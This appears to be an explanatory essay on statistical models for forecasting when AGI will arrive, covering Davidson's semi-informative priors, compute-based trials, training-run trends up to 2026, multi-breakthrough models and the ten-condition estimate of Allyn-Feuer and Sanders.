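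The choice could matter. Suppose, for example, that preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 in either case. Of five equally weighted distributions, four imply that AGI is far away and one implies that it is near. Preparing then has an average value of 0.6, so a forecaster who maximises the average won't prepare. A forecaster who minimises the worst regret will prepare, because their maximum regret is 1 if they prepare and 2 if they don't. This objection applies to how people might use the forecast and doesn't affect the calculation of the 2.6%.

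A very early start date affects the forecast slightly more than v does. In the central case, a start in 2000 gives a 4.8% chance of AGI by 2036, a start in 1945 gives 4.1%, and a start in 1650, around the time philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols, gives 2.3%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gives only 0.22% if ancient and modern years count equally. To avoid counting them equally, Davidson weights each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress in France, for which long records exist. The seven millennia before 1956 then amount to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 3%.

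Researchers' failure to build AGI since 1956 does little to support the common argument that it must be far away. Even if a forecaster had started from Laplace's 1/2, seventy failures would leave a 12% chance of AGI in the next ten years. A forecast of 1% or 2% therefore has to come mainly from a belief, which may be right, that AGI was always likely to take centuries.

### No first trial, and no two trials alike

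A critic in the comments on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* doubts that it makes sense to talk about a clear-cut first trial, let alone to give it a probability. In the model itself, it doesn't matter much which trial is called the first. With v = 1, a forecaster who begins in 1956 with N = 300 and sees seventy failures ends up with the same distribution over later dates as one who begins at the end of 2026 with N = 370. Only the total of 370 matters, so nobody has to identify the year of the first real attempt. Start dates do matter in the reference classes, though, because the finding that ambitious technologies took a median of 75 years depends on when each project began, and those dates may be just as hard to settle.

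The same critic mainly objects that the trials are not alike. Ancient Greek inventors could not have produced an electric light bulb even with thousands of people working for hundreds of years. Expensive, short-lived electric lights appeared early in the nineteenth century, and dozens of incandescent designs existed by its later decades. On this view, the chance of success stays close to zero for a long time, then rises steeply once the prerequisites are in place. Another commenter replied that Edison's search for a filament was a lottery, since carbonised cotton would have worked if he had tried it first, but the critic accepts constant odds for the short period of that search.

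The critic is right about how inventions happen. In the model, the estimated chance of success falls every year, from 1/300 in 1957 to 1/370 in 2027, even though researchers in 2027 will have seventy more years of results to build on. Davidson agrees that a realistic model would give the earliest trials a lower chance. He suggests, as one remedy, a later start date such as 1966, on the assumption that AGI was out of reach before then. He admits that this is not fully satisfactory, because the chance would rise gradually rather than jump from zero in a single year. The later start also raises the probability of AGI in the ten years after 2026 only from 2.6% to 2.7%. He also built variants in which AGI requires several separate achievements, and after a few decades their estimates stay within a factor of two of the simple model's.

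Appendix 12 of the report develops his main defence, that the trials matter only for the distribution they produce. The first-trial probability sets the distribution's starting height, and the number of virtual successes determines how fast it falls, both at first and in the tail. To test how much the shape matters, he considers a distribution in which the probability for each year stays constant after 1956. In the central case, this gives 5.3% by 2036, compared with 4.2% under the beta-geometric. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the figures are 16% and 8.9%. He concludes that another distribution would probably change the answer by less than a factor of two if the forecaster kept the same beliefs about how hard AGI is, though he concedes that the argument is not conclusive.

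A rough calculation with a rising hazard supports him. The central case gives a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years. If the forecaster keeps that figure but believes that the hazard has grown in proportion to the years since 1956, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 rises from 2.6% to 4.2%. If the hazard has grown with the square or the cube of that time, the chance is about 4.8%, still less than double. The forecast can be smooth even if there is a sharp threshold, provided that the forecaster has no idea when the threshold will come.

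The defence fails when someone has a reason to single out a particular period. A forecaster who put the whole 25% between 2026 and 2036 would multiply the result almost tenfold. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to single out a few years using the information available in 1956. That seems correct, but it does not rule out doing so with the information available in 2026. The model also leaves out changes that come from outside research. The academic reviewer who objected to single probabilities pointed to examples such as a government hostile to AI or a pre-emptive attack on a country that seemed close to AGI.

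### Evidence about current systems

When near-term probabilities are too high, Davidson's simplest correction is to count as failed trials the years in which the forecaster can already rule out AGI. Ruling it out through 2025 lowers the central yearly-trial estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9%. This corrects the high near-term figures, but it can only lower the forecast.

If recent progress suggests that AGI will arrive sooner than the prior implies, the forecaster has to update using Bayes' rule, and the amount of evidence needed depends heavily on the prior. A 2.6% chance is odds of about 1 to 37. To raise it to 50%, the evidence must be about 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. For the model with b = 0, which starts at 12.5%, a ratio of 7 is enough. Two people could therefore agree about what AI systems can do, and how strongly that counts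 as evidence, and still disagree about the next ten years because one of them gives more weight to how long other technologies took.

Davidson's imaginary forecaster, isolated since 1956, receives yearly reports on the resources going into AI research. A model with calendar-year trials ignores this information, although using it requires no judgement about capabilities. The model counts 1957, when only a handful of people worked on AI, as equal to 2026. Defining trials by research inputs removes that assumption, and changes the forecast more than adjusting the start date or the number of virtual successes does. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% when he counts growth in researcher-years, and to 15% when he counts growth in computing power.

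## Trials counted in computing power: how hardware trends enter the rate

When Davidson counts trials in researcher-years or computing power, the general rule for exposure applies: the hazard per year is λ × dE/dt, the chance of success per unit of the input times the units that a year adds. Nobody knows λ, so the forecaster estimates it as in the Poisson model, with units of the input in place of years. This gives

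h(t) = v/(B + E) × dE/dt,

where v is the number of virtual successes, E is the exposure so far without AGI, and B is the amount of past failure that the prior is worth when v = 1.

Faster growth in the input immediately raises the hazard through dE/dt. It also makes E larger, so the estimated chance per unit falls sooner if AGI does not arrive, which partly offsets the increase.

### Trials as percentage gains

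Davidson defines a trial as a 1% rise in the input. Under steady exponential growth, every 1% rise takes the same time, so the number of trials a year stays constant. If the largest training run doubles in size every year, there are about 70 trials a year. If it quadruples every year, it doubles twice, so there are about 140. For a given chance per trial, the hazard is then twice as high.

This definition follows from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for progress based on research:

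dA/dt = δ L A^φ.

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and a negative φ means that new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time, from a point when A was negligible, gives

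A^(1−φ)/(1 − φ) = δR,

where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. If φ is less than 1, this rearranges to A = kRᵐ, where k is a constant and m = 1/(1 − φ). A 1% rise in R therefore always raises A by the same percentage. With φ = 0.5, for example, m is 2 and A rises by 2.01%.

Good evidence supports the condition that φ is less than 1. If φ were 1, the growth rate of technology would be proportional to the number of researchers. But over the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while the growth rate of technology stayed roughly constant.

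The last step assumes that each 1% gain in A is equally likely to produce AGI. Davidson defends this by arguing that nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort required, and that successive percentage gains seem to bring similar amounts of qualitative progress. Neither point is a measurement, and a critic could reasonably hold that the later gains matter more.

He also considered treating every researcher-year as an equal trial but rejected the results. If E itself grows exponentially, dE/dt remains a fixed share of E and the hazard never falls. With one virtual success and 11% annual growth in research, the chance of AGI in the coming year would still be about 10% after a thousand years of failure. This definition also concentrates the probability in a narrow band of years, which is hard to justify when the task's difficulty is so uncertain.

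### Researcher-years

The first-trial probability has to change when the definition of a trial changes. Davidson assumes that his yearly estimate of 1/300 is right for a field that grows at a typical rate, which he takes to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers between 1930 and 2014. AI has grown faster than that. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose by about 11.4% a year over the two decades before 2019, and he uses 11% for the growth of researcher-years.

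A year of 11% growth contains about 2.5 times as many 1% rises as a year of 4.3% growth. The 64 years to 2020 therefore count as 159 typical years, and the sixteen years to 2036 count as 40. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

40/(299 + 159 + 40),

or about 8%, compared with 4% for calendar years.

The result depends on how unusual AI's growth is. If the typical field grew at 8.6% a year, the probability would be 5.1%. Estimates of AI's own growth ranged from 3% to 21% a year, which give probabilities of 3.2% and 11%. The probability rises much less than the growth rate because faster growth also implies more failed trials before 2020.

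### From researchers to computing power

For compute trials, Davidson replaces the number of researchers in the equation with the rate of increase of C, the computing power used to develop the largest AI system to date. The same steps give A = kCᵐ, so a trial is a 1% rise in C. He would have preferred the total computing power used in AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast.

A percentage rise needs a starting amount above zero, so he starts from the computing power that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by 11 OOMs. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the largest system at the time, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost around $4.6 million. Spending had therefore risen by 6.7 OOMs, which together with the fall in price raised C by 17.7 OOMs. One OOM contains 231 rises of 1%, so this amounts to about 4,090 failed trials. Starting from $100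 instead would raise the final probability by only about two percentage points.

The first-trial probability depends on X, the number of doublings of C that have the same chance of producing AGI as one doubling of total researcher-years. Davidson bases X on an OpenAI study of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. If total researcher-years grew by 11% a year, they roughly doubled over that period, so one doubling of research had the same effect as about 5.5 doublings of computing power. Davidson uses X = 5 as his central value, but the true figure could be higher because researchers also contribute in ways the benchmark doesn't measure.

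An X of 5 is consistent with the common view that computing power drives AI progress, because computing power grows much faster than research. Researcher-years growing at 11% a year take almost seven years to double, while the computing power used in training runs, if it grows fivefold a year, doubles more than twice annually. Each doubling of computing power counts for only a fifth as much as a doubling of research, but computing power still contributes about three times as much each year.

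In the yearly model, the prior was worth 299 years of failure. At 4.3% growth, those years contain about 18 doublings of researcher-years. With X = 5 they become 91 doublings of computing power, or 27.3 OOMs. If C grows by D OOMs after 2020, the chance of AGI is

D/(27.3 + 17.7 + D).

Davidson assumed that the price of computing would fall by another two OOMs by 2036, based on Cotra's draft forecasts. (According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra expected computing power per dollar to double every two and a half years, which comes to 1.9 OOMs over the sixteen years.) He combined this with two cases for spending on the largest run. If spending reaches $100 million, D is 3.3 and the chance is about 7%. If it reaches $100 billion, D is 6.3 and the chance is 12% or 13%.

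The exchange rate has a large effect on these figures. For the $100 billion case, X = 1 gives 22% and X = 10 gives 8.1%. With X = 1, even a sceptical first-trial probability of 1/3000 per year gives 8.1% by 2036, compared with 0.5% when trials are calendar years. The absence of AGI before 2020 is a reason to doubt such a low X, because with the central first-trial probability of 1/300, X = 1 would have implied a 76% chance of AGI by then, compared with 39% for X = 5.

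### How the central estimate reaches 15%

The exchange-rate model yields 9.5% when the two spending cases are given equal weight. Davidson's central estimate for compute trials is 15%, because he averages this model with three others that use biological estimates of the computing power required. These estimates include 10²⁴ FLOP for the activity of a human brain over thirty years and 10⁴¹ FLOP for the activity of all animal nervous systems throughout evolution.

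| Model | Main assumption | $100 million run by 2036 | $100 billion run by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate | X = 5, count starts in 1956 | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime | 50% chance by 10²⁴ FLOP, count starts in 1956 | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolution | 50% chance by 10⁴¹ FLOP, count starts at 10²¹ FLOP | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 80% chance spread evenly over the OOMs from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP | 15% | 29% |
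| Average | Equal weights | 11% | 20% |

The evolution model's median requirement is 17 OOMs above the lifetime model's, yet it gives AGI a higher chance by 2036 because it starts counting trials at a higher level of compute. It rules out AGI below 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what a human brain would use in two weeks, on the assumption that developers would need to run a system for at least that long to remove its faults. GPT-3 was only 2.5 OOMs above this level, so few trials had failed, whereas the lifetime model counts 17.7 OOMs of failure since 1956. Much of the increase from 9.5% to 15% therefore comes from leaving out old failures and has little to do with hardware growth.

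Davidson's range for compute trials is 2% to 25%. The low end combines $100 million of spending with a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and X = 10, and the high end combines $100 billion with 1/100 and X = 1. The number of virtual successes, v, matters more than with calendar-year trials, because AGI was more likely to have arrived already under the prior. If every count starts in 1956, cutting v from 1 to 0.5 lowers a central estimate of 12% to about 9%.

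### The largest training runs since 2020

Training compute has grown much faster than either of the spending cases implied. The table lists some of the runs that set records.

| System | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | OOMs above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 |
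| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 |

The $100 million case allowed for 3.3 OOMs of growth between 2020 and 2036, or about 770 trials, and about 745 of them had taken place by July 2025. Growth over those five years averaged 0.64 OOMs a year, compared with 0.21 in the $100 million case and 0.40 in the $100 billion case. Spending has also passed the $100 million case. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4.

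The absence of AGI after so much growth in computing power is only weak evidence against the exchange-rate model. Under that model with X = 5, the chance that the 3.2 OOMs between GPT-3 and Grok 4 would be enough for AGI was 6.7%. The fact that they were not enough lowers the estimated chance per OOM from 2.2% to 2.1%.

Most of the figures in the table are estimates. Where developers disclose enough, Epoch AI calculates training compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Otherwise, its researchers may infer the figure from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on systems with known training compute, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, or about a third of an OOM. Such errors barely change the chance per trial, because the denominator in the exchange-rate model is now about 48 OOMs.

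The number of trials in a given year is much less certain. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, but it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Developers may have trained larger systems since then without disclosing it. In its table of models up to June 2026, Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 figure speculative and gives no training compute for closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

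If the public record is complete, there have been no trials since July 2025 and the hazard has been zero, which is hard to believe because systems have kept improving. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, Grok 4 has 147 points and Claude Fable 5 has 161. Some training runs smaller than Grok 4's have also produced better systems. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 scored 150 with about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost the same with about a fiftieth. Neither run counts as a trial under Davidson's definition, because neither set a new compute record.

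The gap exists partly because companies now use a lot of computing power for purposes other than their largest training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how developers test many training methods before committing to a long and expensive run. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any model before it, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers suspect that it lacked those rivals' algorithmic improvements.

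Davidson would have preferred to count the total computing power used for research, which includes those experiments. Under steady exponential growth, this total would eventually supply the same number of trials a year as the largest run. The two measures diverge when the largest run stops growing but experiments continue. Better data on the total may become available. Epoch AI has compared research spending with the cost of final training runs at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, matching the Chinese companies' spending in each period to the models released one quarter later. Trials based on effective compute would also count improvements in algorithms, but they would need their own first-trial probability.

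### What a slowdown does to the hazard

The formulas for the four models are simple enough to rerun with newer inputs. With the inputs from 2020, they reproduce all eight of Davidson's results to within about one percentage point. The next table covers the case where AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026 and the largest run by then is still 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cost column uses Davidson's price forecast for 2036.

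| Growth of the largest run, 2027–2036 | Total growth | Cost of the largest run in 2036 | AGI by 2036, exchange-rate model | AGI by 2036, log-uniform model | AGI by 2036, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year throughout | 7.0 OOMs | $770 trillion | 13% | 36% | 21% |
| Fivefold a year through 2030, then 1.6-fold | 4.0 OOMs | $800 billion | 8% | 21% | 13% |
| 1.6-fold a year throughout | 2.0 OOMs | $8 billion | 4% | 11% | 7% |
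| No growth | 0 | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nobody could pay for the first scenario, because the run in 2036 would cost $77 trillion even if computing became ten times cheaper than Davidson expected. Growth therefore has to slow from its recent rate at some point in the next ten years, and the forecast depends heavily on when it does. The size of Grok 4's successors so far matters much less, because even if a developer has secretly trained a system with ten times as much computing power, the exchange-rate model's estimate of 13% for a further seven orders of magnitude would hardly change.

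A slowdown in the growth of computing power lowers the hazard immediately. In the exchange-rate model, fivefold annual growth implies a hazard of about 1.4% a year at the start of 2027. If that growth lasted through 2030, the accumulated failures would lower the hazard only to about 1.35%. If growth then fell to 1.6-fold a year, the hazard would drop to 0.4%. With no growth, the hazard would be zero, however much researchers did with the computing power they already had.

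Training runs have been getting longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. This trend may end soon, and Epoch suggests that its end could slow overall growth after 2027. If annual growth fell from 0.7 OOMs to 0.47, or from fivefold to about threefold, the hazard in the exchange-rate model would drop from 1.4% to 1.0% a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, either by building computing clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters.

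A cumulative measure such as total researcher-years keeps rising even if the number of researchers stays the same. But each further 1% takes longer to add, so the hazard falls without reaching zero. In Davidson's example, the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. The initial probability that AGI would take more than 300 years of effort is 60%, and the probability that it would take more than 1.2 million years is still 41%. Under this definition, much of the chance of success depends on the period of exponential growth.

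### A falling hazard and a rising one

The log-uniform model gives higher probabilities than the evolution model in both spending cases, although both start at 10²¹ FLOP and refer to the same upper estimate of 10⁴¹. It gives each of the twenty OOMs between them an equal 4% of the initial probability and reserves the other 20% for requirements above 10⁴¹. The chance that the next OOM succeeds, given that the first E have failed, is

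0.04/(1 − 0.04E).

In the evolution model that chance is 1/(20 + E + 1). The table compares the two.

| Largest run so far (FLOP) | Chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds: evolution model | Same chance: log-uniform model |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 3.7% | 5.2% |
| 10³⁵ | 2.9% | 9.1% |
| 10⁴⁰ | 2.5% | 16.7% |

When GPT-3 was the largest system, the two models almost agreed about the next tenfold increase. Their estimates have since diverged because they treat failure differently. In the evolution model, every failure is evidence that AGI is harder than the forecaster thought, and there is no level of computing power by which it must have arrived. In the log-uniform model, the forecaster is already fairly confident that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough, so a failure rules out one part of the range and makes each remaining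 part more probable. Similarly, if someone is fairly sure that their lost keys are in the house, each empty room raises the chance that they are in the next one.

In the log-uniform model, the chance of transformative AI rises with each successive OOM of computing power, but the hazard per year can still fall if growth slows. If computing power grows fivefold a year, the model implies a hazard of about 3.6% a year at the start of 2027 and 4.2% by the end of 2030. If growth then dropped to 1.6-fold a year, the hazard would fall to about 1.2%.

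Davidson recommends the log-uniform distribution to forecasters who trust an upper limit. His trial model fits an upper limit as badly as it fits an end date. With one virtual success, the model would require someone who is sure that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ FLOP, and 95% confident that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰, to put more than half of the probability below 10²¹.

The log-uniform model therefore suits forecasters who have a well-founded upper limit, but its forecast depends on where they set that limit. If a forecaster lowered the top of the range from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁵ FLOP and still reserved a 20% probability for higher requirements, the chance that the next tenfold increase after Grok 4 succeeds would rise from 5.2% to 8.5%.

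## Models that count breakthroughs

In all the models so far, a single success brings AGI, so AGI could in principle arrive in the first year of research. If AGI needs several separate breakthroughs, very early arrival becomes much less likely, because all of them would have to come quickly. Counting breakthroughs also lets a forecaster take into account how many researchers have already made, which the earlier models leave out.

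### A fixed number at a constant rate

Suppose AGI needs n breakthroughs, which arrive one at a time by a Poisson process with a known rate λ. AGI has not arrived by time t if fewer than n breakthroughs have occurred. Adding up the Poisson probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1 breakthroughs gives

S(t) = exp(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)ⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!].

The wait then follows an Erlang distribution. Its mean is n/λ and its standard deviation is √n/λ, so the spread relative to the mean is 1/√n. This relative spread shrinks as the number of required breakthroughs grows, because short and long gaps between breakthroughs partly cancel.

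Take a forecaster who expects AGI in 25 years on average. If it needs one breakthrough, λ is 0.04 a year, and the chance of arrival within five years is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18%. If it needs five, λ must be 0.2 a year to keep the same mean. On average, five years then bring only one breakthrough, and the chance that they bring at least five is

1 − exp(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24),

or 0.4%.

| Breakthroughs needed | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years | Median | Time by which arrival is 90% likely |
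|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 33% | 17 years | 58 years |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% | 23 years | 40 years |
| 20 | Under 0.001% | 0.03% | 25 years | 32 years |

The hazard also depends on the number of breakthroughs required. With one, it stays at 4% a year, but with five it rises from about 0.3% a year after five years to 8% after twenty-five, if AGI has still not arrived. This rise resembles the history of the electric light bulb as the critic of Davidson's model described it.

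The version with separate trials uses the negative binomial distribution. If each trial produces a breakthrough with probability p, the chance that the nth breakthrough comes on trial m is

C(m − 1, n − 1) × pⁿ × (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ⁿ,

where C(m − 1, n − 1) is the number of ways to place the first n − 1 breakthroughs among the first m − 1 trials.

Both versions depend heavily on how many breakthroughs remain. If researchers have already made three of the five, the chance of AGI within the next five years is 26% instead of 0.4%. Few people would claim to know how many remain, or even n.

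### An unknown number and an unknown rate

Uncertainty about either quantity makes early arrival plausible again. The average wait is still 25 years in each row of the next table. The last row uses the gamma prior on the rate from the Poisson model, with v = 2 and b = 5 years.

| Assumption | Chance within 5 years | Median | Time by which arrival is 90% likely | Chance of more than 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
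| Five breakthroughs, known rate | 0.4% | 23 years | 40 years | 0.002% |
| One to nine breakthroughs, all equally likely, known rate | 11% | 23 years | 48 years | 0.04% |
| Five breakthroughs, unknown rate | 11% | 14 years | 49 years | 3% |

Uncertainty about how many breakthroughs AGI needs raises the chance of early arrival, because it might need only one or two. Very long waits stay rare, since even nine breakthroughs seldom take a century at this rate. The tail of the waiting-time distribution changes more when the rate of breakthroughs is also unknown. It then becomes a power law with exponent v, as in the Poisson model, whether AGI needs one breakthrough or fifty.

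Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, combines both kinds of uncertainty. The paper studies how households save if they expect TAI and believe that their wealth will determine how much AI labour they control. Each month is a trial that may produce a breakthrough. Giving p a beta prior, with v virtual successes and w virtual failures, turns the negative binomial into a negative beta-binomial distribution. The chance that the nth breakthrough comes in month m is then

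C(m − 1, n − 1) × B(v + n, w + m − n)/B(v, w),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the probabilities of a beta distribution add up to 1. Maresca treats n as random too, within fixed limits, and averages over its possible values.

The beta prior is meant to reflect differences in difficulty between breakthroughs, but in the standard form of this distribution a single unknown p applies to all of them. An early breakthrough is therefore evidence that later ones will come sooner. Households in the model can't use this evidence, because they learn each year only whether TAI has arrived. Maresca suggests extending the model to let them observe breakthroughs.

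Maresca fits the curve to Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and to those on the prediction site Metaculus, so it is not independent evidence about the date. The fit is mainly meant to smooth those forecasts and let readers enter their own beliefs about breakthroughs. To simplify computation, Maresca also cuts the distribution off at 60 years and assigns any remaining probability to TAI never arriving. In the last row of the table above, that rule would move about 7% of the probability from "late" to "never".

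### Parallel tasks and successive steps

Davidson adapted his yearly-trial model in a similar way. In his conjunctive variant, AGI requires several independent tasks, such as automating teaching or driving, and researchers work on all of them at once. Each task has its own beta prior. If F(t) is the chance of completing one task within t years, the chance of completing all k of them is F(t)ᵏ.

He points out that many definitions of AGI have this structure, because they require high ability in several areas. A model with a single success would be accurate only if progress in all those areas were highly correlated.

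To compare the variants, Davidson keeps the chance of AGI within the first 100 years of research at about 25%, the figure from his central case. With two tasks, each needs a first-year chance of about 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 300 for a single task. The chance of completing both in the first year is about 1 in 10,000. Since the 100-year total stays the same, a higher chance of AGI later in that period must offset the lower chance early on.

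| Number of tasks | AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 6.9% | 4.5% |

The figures for 2026 come from applying the same formula to seventy years of failure. A hundred tasks raise the forecast by less than a factor of two because each task has to be easy. For there to be a 25% chance of finishing all hundred within a century, each must have about a 42% chance of being completed in its first year.

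In the sequential variant, researchers must complete the steps in order and can finish at most one a year. The variant has no simple formula, so Davidson simulated it. With ten steps, the annual chance of AGI stays low for longer than in the simple model, then overtakes it after about fifty years. From then on, the two chances differ by at most a factor of about two.

The variants are so close to the simple model partly because Davidson holds the chance of AGI within 100 years fixed. If he fixes the chance within 500 years instead, the forecast for 2036 can fall. Someone who believes that AGI consists of a hundred independent tasks and is very hard overall can reach a negligible probability this way. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident in that view but gives it some weight.

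The variants also assume only that at least one task remains unfinished. With two tasks and seventy years of failure, there is a 42% chance that both remain and a 58% chance that only one does. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 0.3% if both remain and 5.6% if one does, and the 3.4% in the table is the weighted average. Knowing which case applied would therefore change the answer far more than choosing between the simple and conjunctive models. Davidson deliberately avoids such judgements about the state of AI research, which keeps his method consistent but obscures the strongest reason for counting tasks.

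These models can include hardware as one of the requirements. Epoch AI's review describes a model of whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of an entire human brain, with four requirements: enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, brain scans of sufficient resolution and enough neuroscience to interpret them. The model draws a date for each requirement and takes the latest as the date of emulation. It gives a 25% chance of emulation by 2050, 88% by 2100 and a median of 2064. Faster hardware brings the date forward only in draws where computing power is the last requirement met.

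The model treats the four dates as independent, which Epoch AI considers doubtful because better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience. If the requirements tend to be met early or late together, all four are more likely to be met by an early date than the model implies. TAI might also arrive by another route, so the result is at best a rough upper bound on its date.

### How many insights researchers have already found

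The Median Group, a small research organisation, built a model that estimates how far AI research has come by counting insights, meaning fundamental advances that improve what AI can do without using more resources. According to Epoch AI, the group counted historical discoveries that it judged at least as significant as long short-term memory, a 1997 neural-network design for processing sequences. It fitted a straight line to the cumulative number of these discoveries since 1945.

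The forecaster then supplies a distribution for the share of the necessary insights that researchers have already found. Suppose the count started at zero in 1945 and has risen steadily for Y years. If the share found so far is s, the time still needed is

Y × (1 − s)/s.

In 2026, Y is 81. The remaining wait is 81 years if researchers have found half the insights, about 20 if they have found 80% and 9 if they have found 90%. The number of insights on the list cancels out. The historical data therefore support the assumption of a steady pace, but the date depends on s, which researchers cannot estimate from a list of past discoveries.

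Forecasters can enter their own distribution for s or use a Pareto prior. Epoch AI reports a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. A Pareto distribution for the total wait since 1945, with an exponent of about 0.22 and 73 years of progress by 2018, roughly reproduces these results. This distribution gives only a 14% chance that researchers had found at least half of the insights by 2018. Fallenstein and Mennen derived the same curve, but the exponent here is much smaller than the 0.5 to 1 that Davidson considers reasonable.

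The assumption that insights arrive at a constant rate could be wrong in either direction. If researchers found the easiest insights first, the pace will slow, and if research effort keeps growing, it may rise. A list of great discoveries also depends on hindsight, since people have had less time to recognize the importance of recent work. By design, a tenfold increase in computing power has no effect on the forecast, which is hard to defend unless hardware contributes nothing to the discovery of insights. Epoch AI's staff gave the model 3% of their total weight when they compared five timeline models.

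### Ten conditions for 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reach a low probability by a different method: they list ten conditions and estimate the probability of each, given that the earlier ones hold. They define transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all economically valuable work for less than $25 an hour and is already in use on a large scale. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between roughly 10% and 45%.

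| Condition | Probability, given the earlier conditions |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and produce them in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
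| Regulation does not derail development | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail development | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The first five conditions alone bring it down to 1.1%, so the low result doesn't depend on wars or regulation.

The condition on running costs has the lowest probability, which depends mostly on a hardware forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and they are 80% confident that AGI will need computing power within four orders of magnitude of that. They estimate that 2023 hardware was about five orders of magnitude behind the brain in cost and energy efficiency, and they expect hardware to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in fifteen years. AGI could then meet the cost limit only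 if it needed at most about a thousandth of the brain's computing power. If their range is a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the probability is about 17%, close to their figure.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. Davidson's biological models use 10¹⁵ operations a second, the median from a study by his colleague Joe Carlsmith. Using that figure in the same calculation raises the probability of meeting the cost condition from 16% to nearly 80% and the final probability to about 2%.

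Readers often suspect that long chains of this kind are biased towards low answers, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves concede that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". Any such bias must come from the inputs, because the product of the conditional probabilities is exactly the probability that all ten things happen.

Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of several required steps could get too low an answer if they estimate each probability as though the earlier steps told them little. Suppose five steps each have a 50% chance when considered separately. Multiplying gives a 3% chance of completing all five. But suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy, in which case each step has an 80% chance, or hard, in which case each has a 20% chance. The probability of completing all five is then 16%, about five times as high. Each success is evidence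 that the research is easy, so the correct conditional probability rises from 50% for the first step to 80% for the fifth.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they avoided this error. They assume, for example, that a world on the way to AGI builds chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does, and faces higher risks of war and regulation. Whether they went far enough depends largely on whether an AGI that is still too expensive for wide use could design better chips and robots. If it could, the later technical conditions should have high probabilities. They doubt that it would speed up hardware progress much, because energy efficiency is close to limits set by semiconductor physics.

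Small errors in the same direction also compound. Doubling the odds of every condition, so that 60% becomes 75% and 90% becomes 95%, raises the product from 0.4% to 3.3%. Doubling the odds of a single 0.4% forecast would raise it only to 0.8%. If the forecaster also uses Carlsmith's figure for the brain, the product rises to about 11%, just inside the judges' range. So a forecaster can get above 10% without extreme optimism about any one condition, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think getting that high would take unreasonable probabilities.

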